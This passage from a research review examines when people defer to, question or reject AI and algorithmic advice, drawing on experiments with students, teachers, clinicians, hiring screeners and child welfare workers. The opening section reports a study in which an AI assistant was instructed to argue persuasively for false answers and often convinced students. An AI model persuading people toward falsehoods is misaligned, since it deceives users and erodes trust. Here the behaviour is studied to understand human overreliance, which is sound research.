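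Talking with the assistant made people more likely to accept a falsehood, so persuasion did not protect them from error here. In some circumstances, though, arguments did help people tell true from false. Among students who disagreed with the assistant on the first four questions and never learned the answers, 81% accepted its answer in conversation when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. With the single line, the figures were 25% and 32%, so students followed it no more often when it was right. The students had felt sure of their own answers to these questions. In the first two experiments, participants felt unsure about the last question, and the assistant was equally successful with true and false answers. People seem to need some knowledge of a subject to recognize a bad argument.

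Deference depends on knowing how reliable the source is, and people learned how reliable the assistant was only when they could see the correct answers. In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answers, and on the last question 95% adopted the assistant's answer if it had been right four times, 80% if it had been right twice and 61% if it had been wrong every time. In the second experiment, 128 students did not see the correct answers, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Students were so unsure of their first answers that about 40% would have switched by chance.

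Trust in the assistant was high from the first question and fell only when people saw errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to build gradually. Their fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. On the first question, people who disagreed with the adviser switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to a human's 50% of the time. The researchers had described both only as "an advisor", but 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI.

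Few assistants have instructions to mislead their users, so these rates do not predict how often people adopt false answers in ordinary use. The finding about feedback is more likely to apply there. A loan officer waits months or years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and until then is in much the same position as the students who never saw the answers.

### Changing the source or the direction of the advice

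In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) kept the advice the same and changed its source. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and attributed the mark at random to a colleague or an AI grader. A list showed which of the five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the mark should have been 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it should have been 2. The teachers then gave their own marks.

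A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would be 3 points off. The average teacher was 1.38 points off when the mark was attributed to a colleague and 1.58 points off when it was attributed to an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label added 0.30 points to the error, or 22% of the average error with the colleague label. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. Teachers left about half of the harsh error in place under either label, and the AI label explains only a small part of that. The effort of checking cannot explain much either, because the teachers only had to count the correct answers.

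Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to perceived ability, arguing that teachers let harsh marks stand because they thought the AI was more competent than the colleague. This explanation fits the teachers' ratings poorly, because they rated the AI as less able in both versions, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so they may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to suit the mark they had just given. It is still unclear why the label made a difference.

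Researchers can also reverse the advice and see whether people follow it just as readily. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) did this in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington and Indiana University. Its 528 participants screened applicants for 16 occupations, half high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. Names and memberships of student and ethnic associations signalled the applicants' race. The researchers matched the work histories for quality and simulated the AI's recommendations.

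Participants chose White and non-White applicants at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. They did so whether the AI followed common American stereotypes, for instance by preferring White applicants for high-status jobs, or went against them. Deference explains this result better than the idea that the recommendations merely gave people an excuse to act on their own stereotypes, because recommendations that went against those stereotypes should then have had much less effect.

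The resumes were matched, so using the AI's recommendation to break a tie between equally good applicants does no harm in that one choice. The harm appears only over many choices, if the recommendations keep favouring the same group. A participant who compared each recommended applicant with the others would have found nothing wrong with the recommendation, so checking case by case is a weak defence against this kind of bias. Drawing attention to the pattern might help more. Participants were 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotypes when they took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before the screening.

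In certain conditions, the AI's bias could sway even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. Their responses may be closer to following advice despite doubting it than to accepting it.

### Low confidence and the effort of checking

The physicians and teachers could form their own view before deciding whether to follow the advice. People often turn to an AI because they have no view of their own, but they could also say that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how AI advice affects this choice. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that their chatbot almost always got wrong.

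In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was as strong when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%. Across the conditions without payment for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than using the AI only when they didn't know the answer.

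Three of the experiments also tested payment. Participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for declining to answer. In the experiment that repeated this rule with every question, people with AI got 76% of the questions wrong and 16% right, and declined the other 8%. They lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without AI. Declining every question would have cost them nothing. Still, motivation explained part of the deference, because payment made people more careful. When paid, people with access to AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they answered more questions correctly.

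Time pressure can also make people less likely to correct faulty AI advice, because checking takes time. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026), a news report, describes experiments in which 1,372 people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. A 30-second limit reduced their tendency to correct the AI by 12 percentage points.

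Low confidence after following advice may be a sign of deference, since someone who has found a good reason should feel surer than someone who has given way. The physicians who followed the system over their own reading had an average confidence rating of 1.81, against 3.30 for those who actively considered both sides. High confidence, however, is not evidence of persuasion. Among Marcoccia and colleagues' participants, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, although only 10% of the answers were correct. The results probably differ because the physicians had a conflicting view of their own, while most of Marcoccia and colleagues' participants had no memory of the film detail to compare with the chatbot's answer.

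### When deference is reasonable

These experiments used far more wrong advice than a good system would give, and when a system is more accurate than the person, deferring to it can be the sensible choice. Suppose a physician is right with probability p and a system with probability q on a yes-or-no question. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the probability that it is the system is

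q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

The novices in Jussupow and colleagues' study were right 77% of the time without advice and had been told to expect a system that was right 90% of the time. If their errors and the system's were independent, the system alone would be right in 20.7% of cases (0.90 × 0.23) and the novice alone in 7.7% (0.10 × 0.77), so the system would be right in about 73% of disagreements. Even if the errors are not independent, the system is more likely to be right in a disagreement whenever it is more accurate overall than the novice.

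Jussupow and colleagues estimated how the novices would do with a system that really was 90% accurate:

0.9 × 90.5% + 0.1 × 54.5% ≈ 87%

With the system's advice, the novices would be right about 87% of the time, up from 77% alone. A physician who followed every recommendation would be right 90% of the time. In 100 cases, the novices would correct five or six of the system's ten errors but turn eight or nine of its right answers into wrong ones. Jussupow and colleagues argue that physicians and AI together do better than AI alone. Their own estimate does not support this for novices, although the sample is too small for a three-point difference to mean much.

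A person has good reason to defer only if they know how accurate the system is on this type of case, because its average accuracy can mislead. If the system is right on 90% of all scans but only 60% of those from an older scanner, the physician with 77% accuracy should trust her own reading of the older scanner's images.

The film experiments illustrate the same problem. Marcoccia and colleagues say that following the AI cannot count as sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know this, and chatbots answer many questions about films well. Several stronger models often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. Guo and colleagues propose judging a choice by what the person could know, and by that standard some of the deference may have been reasonable. The participants wrongly assumed that a chatbot's general competence extended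 to minor visual details that are seldom described in writing.

Overestimating an AI system can even cancel the benefit of improving it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects. As the AI improves, the worker can put less effort into each project and complete more of them. If the worker judges the AI's ability accurately, total output rises. If the worker overestimates it, they cut their effort too much, and over some range a better AI leads to lower output. Underestimating the AI only slows the gains. The model has not been tested on real workers, but it suggests that trusting an AI too much can do more harm than trusting it too little.

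Deference also requires the person to have no relevant information that the system lacks. Suppose a loan officer would normally be right 77% of the time, but has just confirmed that an applicant is about to start a well-paid job, which raises her chance of being right on this case to 95%. By the formula above, a system with 90% accuracy would be right in only 32% of such disagreements, so she should override it. Several of the Greek teachers mentioned such information, including a student's illness, a learning difficulty or lessons missed because a teacher was away. Some of this information is relevant to what a mark should reward, which cannot be determined from a system's accuracy.

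Having extra information does not always justify an override, because people can overrate what they know, as the radiologists who ignored correct advice did. But a reviewer with no extra information has good reason to defer on every case, and if she does, she will be exactly as accurate as the system and catch none of its errors, so there is no reason to have her review the decisions.

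## Questioning advice and following it anyway

People can doubt a recommendation and still think it is probably right. Suppose a loan officer follows a recommendation to approve a loan, even though the applicant's stated income looks too high for the job. If she thinks the recommendation has a 60% chance of being right, following it is still her best guess, since she can only approve or reject. If she gives it a 30% chance, she must have a reason to follow it other than the quality of the advice, such as a bonus, a rule or the fear of blame. When advice has several parts, she can also follow the parts she believes and drop the others.

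### Doubts about the fairness guidance

Some participants who received guidance in Yang and colleagues' experiment doubted parts of it and used others. One could not see why country of origin should matter, or why a specialist profession should be a sign of low income, but found employment status and working hours persuasive. Another thought some hints were accurate and others questionable, and prioritized some of them.

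Participants who kept only the parts of the guidance they found plausible may have made it less effective. Country of origin presumably correlates with race more closely than working hours do, so a participant who kept working hours and dropped country of origin may have removed the part that did most to reduce the gap between White and non-White people.

By contrast, among people who saw only their bias figures, those who questioned the need to equalise the percentages said that they had ignored the advice and decided for themselves. Yang and colleagues argue that the guidance explains this difference, because people who could see the criteria could consider them and decide which to adopt.

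Another possible explanation is that the instructions and the bonus gave participants a reason to follow even guidance they doubted. But both groups had the same instructions and bonus, so these cannot by themselves explain why only the guidance group reported following despite doubts. They may still have been necessary. The researchers did not vary the bonus, so nobody knows whether the doubters would have followed the guidance without it.

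The two groups also had different doubts. Many people with bias figures rejected the goal of equal percentages, which left them little reason to pursue it except the money. But someone can think country of origin is a poor criterion and still want to judge fairly. The comparison therefore doesn't show how people with the same doubt respond to different kinds of advice.

The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, because it relies on people's own accounts of what they did. Yang and colleagues quote one participant from the bias-figures group as an example of doubting the advice without following it. But this person found it cumbersome to adjust the numbers and wondered what fairness was when "matching numbers based on race rather than ability", which sounds like following the advice while doubting it.

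### Following part of a plan

A person can also accept some parts of a treatment plan and not others. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding, from real patient records, how to treat four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to change the fluids and whether to change the vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They saw an AI recommendation for every patient except the first.

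The system was trained on the records of 18,143 patients. It assigned each patient to one of 750 possible states and recommended one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for the next four hours. Nobody knows the best treatment in such cases, so the researchers could not judge whether the recommendations were right. They chose cases in which the system disagreed with what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

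Sivaraman and colleagues found four patterns in the recordings. The last column of the table sums their counts of decisions that the advice wholly or partly influenced.

| Pattern | What the clinician did | Clinicians | Decisions with advice | Decisions influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Decided alone every time | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiate | Took some parts of the advice and dropped or changed others | 12 | 36 | 18 |
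| Consider | Either followed the whole recommendation or decided alone | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Rely | Accepted at least part of the advice every time | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| All | | 24 | 72 | 27 |

Half of the clinicians negotiated, but the advice influenced only half of their decisions. Across all four groups, it influenced 27 of 72 decisions, fewer than half.

In 14 of their 36 decisions, the negotiators accepted the recommendation on fluids or on vasopressors, but not both. One started to follow advice to begin vasopressors, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and added some. The negotiators considered the recommended dose in 12 decisions and usually rejected it. Others changed the timing. One had no real objection to a vasopressor but would give fluids first and add the drug only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours.

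A measure of complete agreement would miss most of the advice's apparent influence. By that measure, the advice seemed to matter little, since clinicians who saw a recommendation chose both of its parts about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for those who had not seen it. But clinicians with advice were also less likely to choose the treatment most senior doctors preferred, doing so in 50% of cases instead of 63%. When they departed from that treatment, they adopted the system's full plan in only 6 of 36 decisions. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but the pattern fits clinicians settling on something between the usual treatment and the recommended one.

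A compromise of this kind can be worse than either plan. The system estimated the value of doses in combination, and clinicians' experience is also with treatments given together. If a clinician takes the fluids from one plan and the vasopressors from the other, the system's estimate and the clinician's experience may both no longer apply. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how such partial reliance affects patients.

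In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 public officials who work in children's services in the United Kingdom and the United States about three tools that help them identify children at risk. Nine combined the tool with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it. Two people are counted twice because they did different things at different times. One of the nine looked again at cases they had decided not to pursue when the tool gave a high score, but did not always change their mind.

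Snow's category of combining covers anyone willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool, so it includes people whom the tool simply persuaded as well as those who questioned its advice but followed it. Deference may also have been more common than the interviews suggest. One practitioner said that staff had been told not to base decisions solely on the tool, so some may have been reluctant to admit that they did. Two of the four sites were not yet using their tool in everyday work, so practitioners there could only predict how they would respond.

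The one practitioner who deferred had first said that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a child the practitioner knew personally and had no concerns about, but who had five flags in the tool. The practitioner said she would investigate immediately. Snow suggests that she may have been cautious rather than deferential, since overlooking an abused child is worse than investigating a safe one. Dropping a case against their own judgement because of a low score would have been clearer evidence of deference and more dangerous for the child, but none of the 13 said they would do this.

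### Standards set by society or an employer

People can follow advice they disagree with because they accept that others have the right to set the standard, as they sometimes do with laws. Yang and colleagues report that 11 of the 49 people who received guidance took the AI's idea of fairness to be the one society requires, even though it differed from their own. Three of the 11 concluded that it was important to consider people from a wide range of perspectives.

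There is little evidence for this interpretation. Neither of the two participants quoted to support it mentions society. One thought the AI had been unfair about country of origin, and the other found the guidance convincing in some parts and unconvincing in others. All participants answered a question about whether the tasks had made them reconsider "the fairness of your own decision and that required by society", so the idea may have come from the question. Yang and colleagues also do not say how many of the 11 followed the guidance.

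An employer can turn advice into a standard more directly by making it part of a procedure. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* draws on a study of Danish hospitals that used AI to interpret medical images. Some clinicians did not accept the system's result until they could reconcile it with what they saw. The article also describes an arrangement, for example in triage, where the system effectively makes the decision and the clinician passes it on or carries it out. The clinician may remain accountable for a decision they had little part in, and any doubts they have may not change it.

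Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes the case of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. When an alert flagged a patient for sepsis, she was sure it was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. The hospital's rules still required nurses to follow its protocol whenever the system flagged a patient, and she needed a physician's approval to override it.

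Scientific American reported a similar case, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. An AI system issued a sepsis alert for a patient whose kidneys were not coping, so a senior nurse told a colleague named Hart to give the patient fluids. Hart refused. A physician with the authority to change the order happened to overhear the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which was a better treatment because it raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

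### Losing confidence in one's own judgement

A person can also follow advice they doubt because they doubt their own judgement more. When an officer and a system give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so her confidence in the two answers must add up to 100%. If her confidence in her own answer falls from 70% to 45%, her confidence in the system's answer rises from 30% to 55%, and she should switch. She may still have serious doubts about the recommendation and have learned nothing new in its favour.

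The fairness guidance lowered people's confidence that their own decisions were fair. One participant was unsure whether the AI was impartial and how to define fairness, but had noticed that they made assumptions about education and occupation. Another did not understand at first why their answers were wrong, but after several corrections concluded that they had been judging people by educational background and job title. They later described the advice as persuasive. The repeated corrections may have revealed a real habit or led the participant to give up a reasonable objection.

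Some of the intensive care clinicians followed the system because they had no strong preference. One would have tried fluids without the system's advice, but was comfortable with the recommended vasopressor because the choice was "a coin toss anyway". The three clinicians in the "consider" group also left the decision to the system mainly when they felt uncertain.

However, less confident clinicians did not always follow the advice. One clinician in Sivaraman and colleagues' study said the recommendation made them question their plan and think harder about vasopressors, but they kept to the plan.

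### Rules that cost money to obey

In the fairness experiment, participants had a financial reason to follow guidance they doubted. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) removed that reason and tested whether people would lose money to obey a pointless rule. Each of the 977 American participants saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a button and kept the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. There was no penalty for pressing early, and waiting helped nobody.

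When the researchers said that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% of participants obeyed it, compared with 63.9% when they said that another user of the recruitment website had chosen it. Neither trust in AI nor attitudes towards it explained who obeyed. People were more likely to obey if they thought one should follow rules in such situations and if they expected others to obey. In the ChatGPT group, 44% said they would obey if hardly anyone disapproved of breaking the rule, and 74% said they would if almost everyone disapproved.

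In an earlier pilot, only 28% of 291 people from the same website said they would impose the rule. Suri and colleagues did not ask participants in the main experiment whether they thought it was sensible, but if those participants held similar views, at least 36% of them (64 minus 28) obeyed a rule they would not have chosen.

The result shows that people will obey without a practical reason, but it may not show that ChatGPT has authority of its own. The rule appeared in the researchers' instructions, so participants in both groups may have been obeying the researchers. Similarly, an officer who follows a score she doubts may be obeying the bank that installed the system.

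### Agreement among several advisers

People may also follow advice they doubt because several advisers agree on it. Psychologists call this informational conformity when a person thinks the majority is probably right, and normative conformity when a person goes along to gain acceptance or avoid the social cost of disagreeing, whatever they believe. In Solomon Asch's experiment, people answered an easy visual question after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer, and they gave that answer too in 37% of trials.

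*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether groups of AI advisers have a similar effect. In its main study, 260 people each made 50 predictions about someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time and gave a short explanation. The table shows how often participants switched to the majority's answer when their first answer had differed from it.

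| Advisers | Income | Reoffending | Second date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, all agreeing | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three, one dissenting | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five, all agreeing | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five, one dissenting | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five, two dissenting | 30% | 21% | 28% |

When one of three advisers dissented, participants switched their answers about half as often. With five advisers, one dissenter significantly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks but not in the income task. Unanimous advice also led people to give up correct answers. In the income task, participants whose first answer was right kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60% when two were wrong and one dissented.

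Most of this could be informational conformity. The advisers used different models, so their agreement was some evidence that they were right, and the unanimous advice was in fact more accurate. Average confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after divided advice. The rise suggests that people believed the answers they switched to, although the average also includes cases in which they had agreed with the advisers from the start.

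A few participants described normative conformity. One wrote that when the advisers formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along". But average ratings of pressure from the AI stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 on a 0-to-6 scale and were no higher with five advisers than with one. Tsuchiya and Baba found a significant link between felt pressure and switching in only one of the nine groups of participants they tested, which could easily be chance. Reluctant conformity to AI advisers seems to happen, but these results do not suggest that it is common.

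### Avoiding blame

An officer who overrides a recommendation and turns out to be wrong may receive more blame than one who followed a recommendation that was wrong. A simple calculation shows how this could lead her to follow advice she thinks is probably mistaken. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0, and overriding a right recommendation costs her an additional b in blame. If the recommendation has a probability p of being right, following it is worth p on average and overriding it is worth (1 − p) − pb. Following is better for her whenever

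p ≥ 1 / (2 + b)

With no additional blame, an officer who cares only about these consequences will follow a recommendation if she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the additional blame, b, is 2, this threshold falls to 25%, so she will follow a recommendation that she thinks is only 30% likely to be right.

Following advice could also reduce the responsibility a person feels. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. Participants could also refuse them all. The last emergency ended in a crash whatever they did, and the researchers then asked how responsible they felt.

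Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. Having more than two made no significant difference. Participants refused every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, and even those with a single option refused it in only about 3%. Refusing would not have saved the drone, so the right to refuse gave them no useful alternative.

A reviewer who can only approve a recommendation or send the case back unresolved may be in a similar position. But Faas and colleagues measured feelings of responsibility after the decisions, so the experiment cannot show that anyone followed the system to avoid blame. Their results also suggest that people with a real alternative continue to feel responsible. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, who were free to reject the advice, mostly disagreed that the AI was responsible for the outcome. People may therefore follow doubtful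 advice more to avoid blame from an employer than to feel less responsible themselves.

### Child welfare workers and risk scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a tool that condenses hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a single risk score for each report. Guidelines strongly encourage workers to investigate the reports with the highest scores, so a worker who doubts a high score has a reason to follow it anyway.

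Many workers doubted the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises research in which workers received little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable and played a "game" together to learn more about it. According to *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023), workers relied more on their understanding of a family's circumstances than on the predicted risk, partly because the tool predicted something different from what they were trying to decide. Both papers also cite research in which workers reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding its mistakes.

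This research documents workers' doubts and overrides, but not how often they investigated a case because of a score they doubted. Snow cites an evaluation of the Allegheny tool in which 39% of practitioners did not refer cases for further assessment when the tool required it. The others may have agreed with the score, trusted it or complied reluctantly, but referral records don't show which.

A score can also change decisions without workers following it. *Better Together* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which only some workers had access to a risk score. Access improved children's outcomes and reduced racial disparities, yet workers with the score shifted their investigations towards children who were at higher risk in other respects, rather than towards those with high scores. Workers may have had more time to examine the immediate concern because the score summarised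 the family's history. A researcher who only compared scores with decisions would have seen no benefit from the tool.

### When doubt can stop an error

Suppose an AI advises a loan officer to approve a loan, and she doubts the applicant's income. If she approves the loan in full anyway, her doubts have no effect on the decision, whereas they change it if she checks the income and then refuses the loan or lends less. A doubt can prevent an error in the case at hand only if it changes the decision, but acting on a doubt can also lead her to depart from good advice.

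Take again a system that is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations. A reviewer doubts w of the 20 wrong ones and r of the 80 right ones, and overrides a share a of the recommendations she doubts, regardless of whether they are right. On average, her number of right decisions is

80 + a(w − r)

Suppose an AI gives a reviewer recommendations on 100 files, and 80 of them are right. If she follows them all despite her doubts, she always makes 80 right decisions. If she doubts 15 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones, overriding every recommendation she doubts raises that total to 85. If she doubts 10 wrong ones and 20 right ones, overriding them lowers it to 70, even though she doubted half of the wrong advice and only a quarter of the right. Because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one, acting on doubt alone improves her decisions only if she doubts wrong advice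 at more than four times the rate of right advice. Checking the file before overriding a recommendation can help her drop unfounded doubts.

People who question AI advice but follow it anyway may still help prevent later errors if they record their doubts and share them. INSEAD Knowledge describes a radiology department that encouraged clinicians to note where they disagreed with an AI system and to discuss patterns in those disagreements.

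No one seems to have measured how often doubt changes a decision and how often people follow the advice in full despite it. Sivaraman and colleagues come closest to measuring partial following. They report 14 decisions in which negotiators accepted one treatment but not the other, but they do not count the decisions in which a clinician doubted the whole recommendation and followed it completely. Snow's figures describe people rather than decisions, and Yang and colleagues do not count the doubters who followed the advice. In Jussupow and colleagues' study, some of the novice physicians who gave up a correct reading had found a reason to believe the advice or had decided to trust the system, so the number who gave one up does not show how many followed advice they still doubted.

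To measure both whether people question advice and whether they follow it, researchers would have to record each person's first judgement, their doubts after seeing the advice and their final decision, in that order and across many cases. Asking about doubts could make people more critical, so researchers would also need a comparison group that received the same advice but wasn't asked about doubts.

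## Rejecting advice

A loan officer who doubts an AI system's recommendation may reject it. She may disagree with the system's criteria or goal, have seen it make mistakes, have information about the applicant that it lacks, trust her own skill more, or dislike being told what to do. Some of these reasons justify rejecting the advice much better than others.

### Disagreement with the criteria or the goal

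Eleven people in Yang and colleagues' experiment rejected the fairness guidance. The reason they gave most often was that they had considered its criteria carefully and disagreed with them. One called the criteria strange and felt forced to use attributes that had played no part in their own decisions. Another did not see why the system had coloured attributes they had ignored, and doubted that following the "fair criteria" would be fair. The guidance was partly meant to point out neglected attributes, which some participants learned from and others found off-putting.

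A third participant who rejected the guidance could not understand why the criteria counted as fair. Some participants who wanted to follow the guidance but couldn't use it gave almost the same explanation. The two responses differ in whether the person still wanted to follow the guidance, which is hard to tell from one or two written sentences.

Yang and colleagues also report that some participants who rejected the advice still adjusted their own criteria. In their example, a participant in the credit task was not persuaded by the hints but noticed a tendency to judge people's ability to pay by their occupation. The quoted answer is better evidence of awareness than of improvement, because when at a loss, the participant relied on how trustworthy the applicant seemed. That judgment was based partly on appearance, which is hardly fairer than occupation.

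People can also reject advice because they disagree with the system's purpose. *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters Influences Their Perceived Trustworthiness* reports three experiments with 1,382 people. Participants were more willing to follow a hiring algorithm if they learned that it selected more women or members of racial minorities than human recruiters did, and less willing if they learned that it selected fewer. They also rated the algorithm as more capable when it selected more people from these groups. They may have reasoned that less biased selection is more accurate, or their approval of the outcome may have made the algorithm seem more capable.

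Someone who rejects advice because they disagree with its goal can be right even if the system is very accurate. If a bank's system predicts which loans will be profitable, a loan officer who wants to avoid lending to people who will struggle to repay has a reason to override some of its correct predictions.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The idea of algorithm aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In three, people used application data to predict how well past business students had done. In the other two, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks using the same data.

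In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's forecasts with the true results, a person's forecasts with the true results, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine their bonus. The person was usually the participant, but in the last experiment it was someone else.

The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, and those who had seen both the model's and the human forecasts were among the least likely. Of the 741 people who saw both, 610 saw the model do better. Even these 610 chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, although this difference was not significant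 in the smaller airline experiment.

Participants' confidence ratings help explain the choice. The table gives the averages from the first experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What participants saw first | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

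Seeing the model's errors clearly reduced confidence in the model. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people's expectations had been far too high. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only about 6. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own expected about 16 from the model and 9 from themselves. They were still too optimistic about the model, but they were right that it was better than they were. Their mistake was to hold the model's errors against it when their own forecasts were worse. Among participants who thought the model would be exactly right more often than they would, 63% chose it if they had not seen its results and 55% if they had.

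People may judge a model's errors more harshly than a person's because they think the model can't learn from them and will keep making them. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) supports this explanation. In its five experiments, involving 1,167 people, participants used an algorithm more when it was labeled as learning.

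In four of the 2015 experiments, people chose between the model and themselves, so overconfidence could explain some of the rejection. In the last experiment, 354 participants chose between the model and another person, which is closer to the strict definition of algorithm aversion. Seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. But their choice applied to every forecast in the next round, while a loan officer can usually accept one recommendation and reject the next. The experiments are therefore better evidence of why people refuse to adopt a system than of why they override it in a particular case.

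### Confidence in one's own skill

One of the 2015 experiments varied the rule for earning a bonus. Some participants earned money only for forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth, while others could be off by up to 20. Participants with the wider target were more confident in their own forecasts (3.20, compared with 2.67 under the other payment rules) and chose the model less often, though their confidence in the model hardly changed. The wider target also made the task easier for the model, so it was no reason for participants to prefer their own forecasts.

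Experts have more reason to trust their own judgment, but they can also trust it too much. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people with expertise in the subject relied less on a decision rule and performed worse as a result. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The radiologists in Jussupow and colleagues' study also ignored correct advice more often than the novices did.

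### Resistance to being directed

One participant in Yang and colleagues' study felt uneasy about being strong-armed by an AI. The researchers connect such comments to psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance, which holds that people push back when they feel someone is taking away their freedom to choose. They may then reject advice they would have accepted as a suggestion.

If people object to losing control, giving some of it back should make them more willing to use an algorithm. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested this by asking 288 people to predict students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. The researchers told them that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust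 each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students.

An adjustable model is at least as useful as a fixed one, since the user can leave every forecast alone, so this result might reflect a hope of correcting the model's mistakes rather than a desire for control for its own sake. The second experiment, with 816 people, makes that explanation less likely. In it, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust it, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by 10 percentiles, 71% by 5, and 68% by only 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5, and those who chose the model with this option changed its forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

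People with an adjustable model also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used it. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts.

Such limited control makes people more willing to accept a forecast, but it would be of little use to someone whose job is to catch a system's errors. If a forecast is 40 percentiles too low, raising it by 2 leaves it 38 too low.

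### When people prefer algorithms

People do not reject algorithms by default. In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, most participants chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance. The students Jones and colleagues studied also trusted their AI assistant at first.

Logg and colleagues found that lay people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They called this algorithm appreciation. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. This helps reconcile the two lines of research, because people may prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's and still prefer their own to the algorithm's. Dietvorst and colleagues' data are consistent with this, since participants bet on the model more often when the alternative was another participant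 than when it was themselves.

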